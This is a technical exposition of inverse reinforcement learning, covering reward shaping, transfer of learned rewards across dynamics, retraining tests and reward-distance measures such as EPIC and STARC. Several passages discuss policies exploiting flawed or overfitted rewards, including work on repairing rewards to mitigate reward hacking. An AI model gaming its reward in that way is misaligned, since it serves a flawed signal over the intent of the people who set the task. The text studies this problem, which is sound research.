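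We can work this out by hand for the expert who presses the better button 71% of the time. For this expert, f must be −0.34 for moves that end in R and −1.24 for moves that end in L. Two moves from the same state differ only in h(s′), so 0.9 times the gap between h(R) and h(L) must equal the 0.9 difference in f, and h(R) is 1 more than h(L). For moves that end in R, f must also be the same whether the agent began in L or in R, so g(R) must be 1 more than g(L). This makes g equal to the true reward up to a constant, and an agent that maximises g goes to R however we wire the buttons.

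### When the split works

Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They argued that a state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics if it reproduces the expert's policy in one suitable world and the true reward is also state-only. If r′ and the true reward r both lead an entropy-regularised agent to the same policy, then for some function k

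r′(s) = r(s) + γE[k(s′)] − k(s)

Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of k over the next states must be the same whatever the agent does. If transitions are deterministic, k must be equal for any two states the agent can reach in one step from the same state. Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition requires such links to connect all the states, directly or through a chain. This condition makes k constant, so r′ differs from r only by a constant.

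The condition fails for a robot on a chequered floor that has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. From any square it can reach only squares of the other colour, so no square leads to both colours and no link connects them. We could add a bonus to every black square without changing the robot's behaviour, since it has to alternate between the colours. If a later version of the robot can stand still, the bonus may make it stop on a black square.

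The argument also relies on the expert's randomness. The faulty corridor reward, with 0.8 in A, depends only on the state, but it still failed on the slippery floor. It fits an expert who always goes right, but it wouldn't reproduce the exact action probabilities of an entropy-regularised expert.

Random outcomes cause a further problem, because then only the average of k has to match. Suppose both buttons in the two-state world do the same thing and lead to L 75% of the time and to R otherwise. L and R are linked, so the condition holds. But the agent's choice makes no difference, so an entropy-regularised agent presses each button half the time whether its reward for R is positive or negative. No algorithm could recover even the sign of that reward. The theorem as stated does not exclude such worlds, although Fu and colleagues' separate proof that AIRL recovers g assumes deterministic outcomes.

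Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give a stricter condition that covers this case. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) express it as the rank of a matrix. They take the table of transition probabilities for one action, subtract the table for each other action from it, and stack the differences. A state-only reward can be recovered up to a constant from a single entropy-regularised expert if the stack has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This means the actions must differ enough in where they lead that only a constant function of the state has the same average over next states under every action. With two states and two identical buttons, the differences are all zero, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1.

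Fu and colleagues also claimed a converse, that any reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. This is true of rewards that depend only on states and actions, but not of rewards that also depend on the next state. The version of the shaped reward attached to destinations is a counterexample.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on randomly generated worlds with 16 states, four actions and a reward in only one state. When the learned reward could depend only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward, and an agent trained on it performed optimally after the researchers changed the transition probabilities. When the learned reward could also depend on actions, AIRL recovered a shaped reward, and the agent did only marginally better than one acting at random.

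They then tried two simulated control tasks. In one, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go round the left side of a wall during the demonstrations, but round the right side in the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward led the agent to the goal consistently. Action-dependent rewards encouraged it to take the old path, which was now blocked. The policy that GAIL had learned in the original maze scored −29.9. GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, scored −40.2 with an action-dependent reward and −41.8 with a state-only one.

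In the other task, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forwards. For the test, the researchers disabled and shrank its two front legs, so its original gait no longer worked.

| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | 315.5 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| Policy learned by GAIL on the original ant | −58.8 |

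The ant trained on AIRL's reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. This is good evidence that a learned reward can transfer when a copied policy can't. Still, the ant scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward, so Fu and colleagues' description of the transferred behaviour as "optimal or near-optimal" is too generous here. In these tasks they made the reward term g linear and used a neural network only for the shaping term h, which left the reward little room to overfit.

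The adversarial training may matter less than restricting the reward to states. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, adjusted a state-only reward until the agent visited each state about as often as the expert did. Their method scored 141.1 on the disabled ant, and a maximum-entropy method with the same kind of reward scored 145.5. Their figures for AIRL and the true reward are identical to Fu and colleagues', so the comparison probably mixes two experimental set-ups. Even so, three different algorithms with the same restriction got similar results, and none reached half the score obtained with the true reward.

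### Choosing a training algorithm

AIRL has been hard to reproduce. Ni and colleagues rebuilt it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old experience and gives the policy an entropy bonus. On four simulated bodies, their version never exceeded 19% of the expert's return, even after much tuning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that soft actor-critic (SAC) can work well for imitation if the policy gets several updates for each classifier update. Their version came close to expert performance on four benchmarks, but the rewards it learned transferred badly. They had more success learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses only fresh experience from the current policy, and then using SAC to train on that reward in the new environment. This combination came close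 to SAC trained on the true reward in all five tests, which used three pairs of mazes, a disabled ant and an ant with legs twice as long.

Their explanation is less convincing than the experiments. They prove that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the policy in the original world. But their proof gives an entropy bonus only to the learner, while Fu and colleagues' derivation gives one to both the learner and the expert. The extra term therefore comes from ordinary misspecification, a mismatch between the expert and the assumed model.

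A follow-up paper by some of the same researchers, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), attributes the problem to variance instead. They argue that reusing old experience requires weights to correct for changes in the policy, and that these weights make training unstable. But standard SAC does not use such weights. PPO may well be the better choice for learning the reward, though the reason remains unclear.

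The same paper argues that the dynamics are rarely the reason transfer fails. It proposes replacing the decomposability condition with a test on P, the transition table averaged over the expert's actions. The paper claims that, as γ approaches 1, AIRL recovers the reward if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1, and it shows that large, randomly generated tables almost always pass this test. But the world with two identical buttons also passes, even though the reward can't be recovered there for any γ. The test misses this because averaging over actions removes the differences between them, which are the only source of information about the reward.

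### Rewards that depend on actions

A more basic objection to AIRL's state-only restriction, which is meant to make rewards transfer to new dynamics, is that many true rewards depend on actions. Suppose a robot's true reward penalises motor effort, so it avoids a steep ramp when carrying a heavy load. A state-only reward can account for this only by penalising the ramp itself. When the load is light, climbing takes little effort and the ramp may be the best route, but a robot following the learned reward would still avoid it because the penalty reflects the old load.

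Fu and colleagues' results suggest that restricting the reward to states can lower performance even when the dynamics stay the same. They compared both versions of AIRL on four imitation tasks with the original dynamics. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the average return was 1,839.8 with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The drops on the other three tasks were much smaller. The standard reward for Half-Cheetah penalizes effort, which may partly explain the larger drop there.

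Before choosing the form of the learned reward, an engineer needs to know whether the true reward depends on actions. Behavior in a single environment is often not enough to tell, because an action-dependent reward can fit any policy that a state-only reward can.

### Watching one objective in two worlds

Another remedy leaves the reward unrestricted but requires demonstrations from more than one world. In the two-state world, an entropy-regularised expert optimising the shaped reward would still press "switch" in L 71% of the time after the rewiring, whereas the real expert would press "stay" 71% of the time, since that button now leads to R. A modest number of demonstrations from the rewired world would therefore rule out the shaped reward.

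Rolland and colleagues worked out when two worlds are enough. Each expert's policy fixes the reward apart from an unknown function of the state, v₁ for one expert and v₂ for the other. Both experts have the same reward, so for every state and action

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The policies and dynamics are known, which leaves 2|S| unknown numbers, the values of v₁ and v₂. The equations determine the reward, up to the usual constant, exactly when

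rank [ I − γ₁P₁ₐ , I − γ₂P₂ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the transition tables for action a in the two worlds, and we stack one such block for each action. For the two-state world before and after the rewiring, this gives four equations in four unknowns. Their rank is 3, as the condition requires, so perfect knowledge of both policies reveals the reward up to a constant, whether or not it depends on actions.

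The experts can also act in the same environment if they discount the future differently. A patient expert and an impatient one with the same reward weigh its immediate and later parts differently, which helps to separate those parts. The condition for this is the same as for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert.

However, some rewards can't be fully recovered no matter how many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues proved this for worlds with an exogenous variable, one that no one's actions affect, such as the weather or, for a small investor, the stock market. People's use of umbrellas can reveal how much they dislike getting wet, but not how much they dislike rain itself, because nothing they do affects whether it rains. This gap is harmless in any new world where the agent still can't control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition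 for when two experts reveal enough to train an optimal agent in a particular third world, even if they don't reveal the whole reward.

All this assumes that the experts share an objective. Two drivers in different cities may want different things, and an algorithm that treats their rewards as equal would attribute the difference in their driving to the roads. Observing one person in two settings is safer, although a person's aims can also change with the setting.

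### Two worlds that are almost no help

The rank condition either holds or fails, which can badly mislead anyone with finite data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with two experts who have the same two states, true reward and discount factor as before, but different buttons. For one expert, either button leads to L 75% of the time. For the other, either button leads to L 25% of the time, except that one of them, when pressed in L, leads back to L with probability 25% + β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero.

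Suppose β is 0.01 and an algorithm returns the negative of the true reward. In the first expert's world, this reward fits perfectly, because the buttons make no difference. In the second expert's world, it is wrong only about the choice in L. In 50.2% of presses there, the expert picks the button that is better for reaching R, while the negated reward predicts 49.8%. Telling these rates apart with any confidence would take tens of thousands of recorded presses. With less data, the negated reward still counts as a good solution to the IRL problem, even though it is the opposite of what the experts want.

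The mistake matters in a third world, where one button in L keeps the agent there, the other takes it to R, and nothing lets it leave R. An agent with the negated reward clings to L, pressing the button that keeps it there 96% of the time. If it starts in L, it loses about 9.6 points of true value, counting the entropy bonus. If it starts in R, it loses nothing because it has no way out. The average loss is about 4.81. (The formula printed in the paper puts the choice of where to go in R instead of L, but that version would give a much smaller loss.)

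Errors in the estimated dynamics make the rank condition even less reliable. If we estimated the effects of two identical buttons from recordings, the estimates would differ slightly by chance, and the worlds could appear to satisfy the condition.

### Measuring how different two worlds are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines. For each world, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a flat space with one dimension per state. From each expert, we learn that the true reward lies on a surface parallel to that world's space. With two experts, we look for where the surfaces meet. A small error in either surface moves the meeting point only a little if they cross at a wide angle, but can move it a long way if they are nearly parallel.

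The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. It is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour in any world. The second principal angle, θ₂, is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that shared direction. The rank condition requires only that θ₂ is not zero. We calculate that θ₂ is about 84 degrees for the two-state world before and after the rewiring, but about 0.4 degrees for the misleading pair with β = 0.01.

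If both experts fall at most ε̂ short of optimal under the learned reward, then in any world the loss from using that reward is at most

ε = ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ]

where η and σ depend on the form of the entropy bonus, the worlds and the range of rewards. With η and σ held fixed, the guarantee for the misleading pair is about 44,000 times weaker than the one for the rewired buttons.

A single expert can also be enough if the new dynamics are close to the old ones, meaning that the largest principal angle between them is small. Small changes in the dynamics produce small angles, so a reward learned on one car should work on a slightly heavier one, even if the reward includes some shaping.

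These guarantees are too weak to guide practice. With ordinary entropy, the bound for two experts contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the weight on the entropy bonus. With R = 1, τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million, and it grows as the expert becomes less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe worst cases.

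Their experiment is more encouraging. They simulated two experts on a windy grid, one with a north-blowing wind and the other with an east-blowing wind, and gave the algorithm between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations from each. Stronger wind made the two worlds more different and widened the angle θ₂. The learned reward was then closer to the true one and worked better in two new worlds, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions rearranged. Engineers could use the angle to compare possible pairs of environments if they know the dynamics well enough to calculate it.

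### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If some environments reveal more about a reward than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a psychologist who studies what a mouse wants by rearranging its maze. They proved that a learner who can try any dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover a state-only reward as fully as possible, even from an expert who never acts at random. We would expect a logarithmic number if each experiment halved the remaining uncertainty. For instance, we could offer the mouse a choice between a guaranteed piece of cheese and a gamble on something better, and adjust the odds until it switches its choice.

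In practice, experimenters have a limited choice of environments and can collect only a few demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a fixed list and receives a few demonstrations in it. This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing the weight of an object is easy but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

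Their method first goes through the worlds in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates, for each world, how sharply the expert's behaviour would change if the reward changed in a given direction. If the behaviour wouldn't change at all, as with potential shaping, a demonstration in that world reveals nothing about that direction. The method picks the world that reveals most about the directions that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

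After n rounds, the worst loss in any world on the list is roughly proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about twice as many demonstrations. The loss falls at this rate because it grows with the square of the error in the reward, and that error shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on how many worlds are on the list, though the initial phase takes longer when there are more. If the learner simply cycled through the worlds, the guarantee would get worse in proportion to their number, since most rounds might go to worlds that provide no new information.

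The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so someone must first identify everything the expert might care about. It also assumes that the expert is entropy-regularised, with a known amount of randomness. If the expert departs from this model, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts that fitted these assumptions. In one experiment, the list contained 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Without the initial phase, the active method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, which is the source of the paper's claim of "up to five times fewer" demonstrations. The version with the initial phase, which the theorem covers, caught up only after about 60.

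The method often chose unsolvable mazes, which few people would think to use for a demonstration. When walls block every goal but leave open space, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it places equal value on every cell it can reach.

In another experiment, the researchers generated lists of ten random worlds, each with 20 states and five actions. In one kind of list, all the worlds differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were much more alike than others. After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method on 1,000 worlds that were not on the list. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

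| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking the worlds in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| An earlier method for choosing worlds | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| IRL in one world | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one world | 15.05 | 20.01 |

On the evenly varied list, most of the benefit came from using several worlds rather than one, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered more when some worlds were nearly redundant.

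The last two rows weaken the usual argument for IRL, because with demonstrations from only one world, copying the expert's actions transferred better than inferring a reward and planning with it. The inferred rewards could depend on actions, so they could include shaping terms. Restricting them to depend only on state might have helped if the true rewards allowed it, but the experiment didn't include this restriction.

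For a world outside the list, the guarantee includes a second error that no number of demonstrations can reduce. This error comes from anything that affects behaviour in the new world but in none of the listed worlds. For example, if the expert could never influence the temperature of a room, the demonstrations can't show what temperature the expert prefers, and a robot with access to the thermostat would have to guess. The only remedy is to add a world where the expert controls the thermostat. That is easy enough, but a machine much more capable than people could influence things that no person has ever been able to control, and nobody could demonstrate what to do with them.

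## Testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it

A learned reward can also fail in the environment it was learned in. Adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL train a policy and a reward together, and researchers often judge the result by how well that policy performs. A stricter test, called retraining, is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. If the original policy behaves like the expert but new policies fail, the reward has overfitted to the original policy.

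*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case in the maze that Fu and colleagues used to test AIRL. The table gives average returns under the true reward; closer to zero is better.

| Reward | Companion policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
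| Learned from comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Both policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the learned rewards failed even with the wall in its original position. This conflicts with Fu and colleagues' result for the state-only reward and is another sign that AIRL's results are hard to reproduce.

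The failure doesn't matter to someone who only wants the companion policy and will discard the reward. But McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method used this way learns a policy, not a reward. Someone who later wants to train a larger network or use a better learning algorithm needs a reward that works without the companion policy.

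### Why the companion succeeds

In adversarial training, the algorithm corrects the reward only in states the current policy visits. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. Early on it often falls over, and the classifier learns to penalise falling. Once the robot walks well, the classifier trains on recordings of walking and may lose what it learned about falls. A new policy trained on the learned reward starts by falling over, so it depends on scores that the algorithm has stopped correcting.

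Older methods are less prone to this problem. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, for example, solves the whole planning problem each time it changes the reward, so it never relies on a policy that has adapted gradually to a series of rewards.

GAIL has a more basic problem, because its finished classifier contains no information about the task. To see why, suppose a state-action pair makes up a share p of the learner's data and a share q of the expert's. The classifier's output D, the estimated probability that the pair came from the learner, is chosen to maximise

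p log D + q log(1 − D)

Setting the derivative to zero gives D = p/(p + q). Once the learner matches the expert, p equals q, so GAIL's reward, −log D, is 0.69 for every pair they visit. For pairs that neither visits, p and q are both zero and the data don't constrain D.

In the two-state world, an optimal expert that starts in L only presses "switch" in L and "stay" in R. Suppose the classifier happens to output 0.3 for "stay" in L. The reward for that press is 1.20, so staying in L forever is worth 12.0, while copying the expert is worth 6.9. If the policy trained alongside the classifier tried staying in L, the classifier would soon learn that only that policy does this, and the reward would fall towards zero. If the classifier is frozen, the reward remains at 1.20, so a new policy would stay in L.

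AIRL's reward doesn't become constant, but it is still unconstrained wherever the data are missing.

### Training rewards that work for new policies

In *EvIL*, Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) tested retraining on simulated walking and running robots, with 100 expert trajectories for each. They first learned rewards with a standard method based on GAIL. New policies trained on the final reward ended with a negative return on Ant and levelled off below the expert on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. These rewards depended only on states, so restricting a reward to states isn't enough to prevent retraining failure.

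They then changed the training procedure and called the new version IRL++. The classifier trains on trajectories from all earlier versions of the policy, so it keeps penalising mistakes that the policy no longer makes. Five classifiers train with five separate policies, and the reward is the classifiers' average score, which gives useful feedback in more of the states a new policy might pass through. The algorithm also resets policies to random behaviour, less often as training goes on. With these changes, new policies performed significantly better, although training was slow on Walker and Ant.

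To speed up training a new policy, Sapora and colleagues added potential shaping. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because an agent then needs to look only one step ahead. In the two-state world, the same shaping hid the expert's goal from a human reader, so a reward that is easy to train on may be hard to read. In larger tasks, the value function isn't known for every state. An estimate taken from the expert's training is likely to be accurate only in states the expert visits, and a new policy starts by visiting others.

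EvIL therefore searches for a potential function by trial and error. It makes 64 random variations of a potential, trains a new policy with each, and measures the area under each learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves sooner. It then adjusts the potential towards the variations that did best. In the experiments, EvIL repeated this 300 times, for a total of 19,200 training runs, most of them cut short. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only when running a simulator takes few resources and can save resource-intensive practice in the real world.

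New policies trained with the evolved shaping matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points more than policies trained with the standard method. Shaping with the expert's value estimate helped on Ant but hindered training on the other three robots. The evolved shaping also helped when the researchers replaced 5% of actions with random ones or changed the robots' limb lengths.

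Shaping doesn't change which policy is best for a reward, so where it improved the final result, the new policies trained without it had probably not reached the best policy. Retraining can therefore give a poor result because of the learning algorithm, even when the reward is sound.

### Good behaviour can make worse training data

McKinney and colleagues studied retraining for rewards learned from comparisons rather than demonstrations. Methods that learn from comparisons also train a companion policy, which produces the trajectories that people compare. On Half-Cheetah, the researchers varied the companion's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of training, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

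Training the companion for longer improved it but made the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, nearly all the compared trajectories showed good running, while with 1 million they covered a much wider range of quality. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward overfitted to good running and gave poor guidance to a policy that couldn't yet run. The same could easily happen in IRL, where the expert's data are good from the start and the learner's improve during training. But the effect didn't appear clearly in the study's small grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

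One of those worlds had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The companion usually stayed there, so the data contained little information about the outer room. Neural networks sometimes gave states in the outer room very high rewards by accident. When the reward came from a single network, some new policies did much better than their companions, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks' outputs, every new policy did at least as well as its companion. Averaging helps because the networks seldom make the same error. If their errors are independent, the error in the averaged reward is typically less than half that of a single network.

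Averaging barely affected the companions, so researchers who tested only them would have missed its benefit. The tasks were simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that the same remedies may not work at a larger scale. Retraining also doesn't fail with every IRL method. McKinney and colleagues point out that new policies matched the expert when trained on rewards from f-IRL, Ni and colleagues' method.

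### Repaired rewards and rewards without a companion

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from flawed hand-written rewards. One reward for managing a pandemic left out the political damage caused by lockdowns, so the policy kept strict rules even when infections were low. The method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and uses the comparisons to learn a correction. The correction mainly lowers rewards that were too high, which are the errors a policy in training would exploit.

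New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in three simulated tasks: controlling a pandemic, managing traffic and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. Longer training gave the same or better results in the first two tasks but eventually worsened performance in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for about as long as the policies used during the repair. That is sensible, but it implies that a stronger learning algorithm might still find faults in the reward. The method also relies on the knowledge in the original reward. Repairing a random reward in a grid world did not produce near-optimal behaviour.

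A more direct way to avoid overfitting to a companion is not to train one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, recover the reward last. They use the fact that an entropy-regularised expert satisfies

λ log π(a | s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing optimally. (This is the version in which the entropy bonus treats all actions alike.) V doesn't depend on the action, so a small change in the action changes Q by λ times the change in log π. A diffusion model, a type of network that turns random noise into realistic examples, can learn from demonstrations how log π changes. The algorithm uses these changes to estimate Q, works out V from Q, and finally fits a reward to

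r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

The algorithm performs each step once, rather than alternating between updating a reward and updating a policy. But the demonstrations determine Q only up to an unknown number b(s) for each state. Changing b adds b(s) − γb(s′) to the reward, which is potential shaping again. The algorithm chooses b mainly by keeping rewards small and requiring values to be zero after a task ends.

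Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered rewards in three mazes and a simulated kitchen. Their method did best or nearly best of the nine methods in most cases. Across all six of their tasks, it took 41% to 69% less time than the fastest alternative, including the time to train the diffusion model. Its recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true rewards, compared with 0.69 for the next best method.

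That correlation is hard to interpret because shaping affects it. Over the four button presses in the two-state world, the correlation between the true reward and the version shaped by the value function is exactly zero.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards, EPIC, that ignores shaping. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

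C(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[ γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′) ]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If someone has added shaping to R, the averages contain the same potentials with opposite signs, so they cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, which removes differences in scale. The distance is

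√((1 − ρ)/2)

This is 0 for rewards that match apart from shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

If we draw states and actions evenly in the two-state world, EPIC converts the true reward to +0.45 for any move that ends in R and −0.45 for any move that ends in L. It converts the version shaped by the value function to the same values, provided that version's scores depend on where a move ends. EPIC therefore correctly gives the two rewards a distance of zero.

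The measured distance from the true reward can change completely with the choice of transitions. Suppose the shaped scores belong to the buttons instead, so that "switch" in L earns 0 wherever it leads. The distance is 0 if we sample transitions from the original world, 0.71 if we weight every combination of state, button and destination equally, and 1 if we sample from the world with the rewired buttons. All three distances are correct for the transitions used, but only the last two indicate that the reward may fail after the rewiring.

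In the maze, EPIC predicted the retraining results well. With transitions from a randomly moving agent, the distances from the true reward were 0.04 and 0.07 for the rewards learned from labels and comparisons, and 0.57 and 0.78 for the two AIRL rewards. Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward called Mirage to make EPIC fail. It matched the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. The random agent rarely went there, so Mirage's distance was only 0.02, but a policy trained on it scored −30.4. Mixing in transitions from an expert raised the distance to 0.40, because the mixed transitions went past the wall but still strayed from the goal.

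They proved that a small distance limits how much true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned reward, if the chosen transitions cover those that the resulting policies make. The limit is loose. In the two-state world with all combinations sampled equally, it is at least 900 times the distance, but an agent can lose at most 10 points, so the limit is useful only when the distance is below about 0.01.

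EPIC also evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room, because it samples the two states in its averages independently. A learned reward can return almost any value for these transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed DARD, which uses a model of the dynamics to choose next states that are at least approximately possible. In a test with a simulated arm, policies trained on a reward learned from labels averaged 82.3, and those trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged 32.8. With transitions from a random policy, EPIC gave the worse reward a smaller distance from the true reward (0.165) than the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse.

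DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same. The distance it computes can also reflect noise rather than a real difference when all the transitions available from a state have nearly equal rewards, as often happens when a robot moves in very short steps.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances that ignore S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. In the earlier example of an unreliable "switch" button, they treat the reward for success and the reward for failure as equivalent, which EPIC does not. One version uses the values V of any fixed policy under the reward being tested:

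c(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

It then scales the results to a common size and measures the distance between them. The worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward is guaranteed to be small when the STARC distance is small, and large when the distance is large. These guarantees apply to one set of dynamics. For example, the button-based reward has a distance of zero in the original two-state world but the largest possible distance after the rewiring.

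Skalse and colleagues say these distances take little computation. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that calculating values in a large world takes so long that it undermines the purpose of avoiding policy training. Their measure, SRRD, adds more averages to EPIC's formula to cope with missing transitions. Missing transitions are common. For example, an agent that can only step to neighbouring cells on a 10 by 10 grid can make fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions.

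However, all these measures need the true reward to check whether a learned reward is correct. Benchmarks have one, but people use IRL in real applications because nobody could write the true reward down. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by several methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. This could expose random errors, but methods that assume the same wrong discount factor could agree on the same wrong reward.

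### Separating the three kinds of overfitting

Without the true reward, engineers can still test a learned reward by running three checks in order.

| Held-out demonstrations | New policy, same dynamics | New policy, altered dynamics | Most likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | – | – | Overfitting to the demonstrations |
| Pass | Fail | – | Overfitting to the companion policy |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Overfitting to the dynamics |

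The held-out demonstrations should include some that break the coincidences in the training data, such as a recording where the laptop is not on the side table. Otherwise a reward based on the table could pass. Even then, a reward can be badly wrong about behaviour that no expert shows, like the spinning arm that Tien and colleagues found. That fault would appear only in the second test, so a failure there points to the companion only if the companion behaves well.

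For the second test, engineers should train several new policies from different random starting points, some for longer than the companion. People can judge the behaviour directly or compare it with the expert's. If a new policy behaves badly, comparing its total learned reward with the companion's can help explain why. A lower total means that training failed to find behaviour the reward favours, so a better algorithm or some shaping may help. If the total is higher, the reward itself favours the bad behaviour.

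A failure under altered dynamics is easy to misread without the second test. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the action-dependent AIRL reward led to a score of −30.7 with the wall in its original place and −29.0 after the wall moved, so the low score after the move isn't evidence of a failure to transfer.

The choice of alteration also matters. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A whenever it is available. A good third test would therefore block A and check whether the new policy goes to B.

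## Inferring rewards from the text of language models and people

Testing a reward under altered dynamics matters much less when the behaviour is writing, because the dynamics of text don't change. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the corresponding Markov decision process, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. These dynamics are fixed, and nobody has to estimate them. This no longer holds if the model also runs programs or talks to people, because their responses become part of the dynamics and can change.

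### What fixed dynamics leave unsolved

Potential shaping can still hide where the reward comes from. Suppose a model answers the question "Is 91 prime?" with "Yes" or "No" and then a reason. The true reward is 1 for finishing with "No" and "7 × 13", and 0 for anything else. We add undiscounted shaping with a potential of 1 for the unfinished answer "No" and 0 for every other text. Writing "No" then earns 1, adding the correct factors earns 0, and adding wrong factors earns −1. Every finished answer keeps its original total, so the best answer doesn't change. But someone reading the shaped rewards token by token would think the correct factors were worth nothing.

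Making the reward depend only on the state, as AIRL does, doesn't help here because the state contains every token the model has already chosen. Fu and colleagues' condition for removing shaping also isn't met. It relies on different paths leading to the same state, and there is only one way to write a given text token by token.

Many researchers avoid the problem as Beigi and colleagues did, by treating the whole answer as a single action. Developers usually train a model to maximise a reward minus β times a penalty for straying from the original model. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the best policy for this objective. Rearranging their formula gives

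r(q, a) = β log [ π(a | q) / π₀(a | q) ] + β log Z(q)

where q is the prompt, a is the answer, π is the trained model, π₀ is the original model, and Z(q) is a number that depends only on the prompt. If training makes one answer four times as likely and another half as likely, the first must have earned about 2.1β more than the second. The unknown Z(q) means we can't compare answers to different prompts in this way.

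The other limitations of inverse reinforcement learning still apply to text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token texts, so any set of demonstrations covers almost none of the possible states. The reward for a new prompt therefore depends on how a neural network generalises, and that network is as hard to interpret as any other. A reward that works for one model's answers may fail on the answers of a model trained later.

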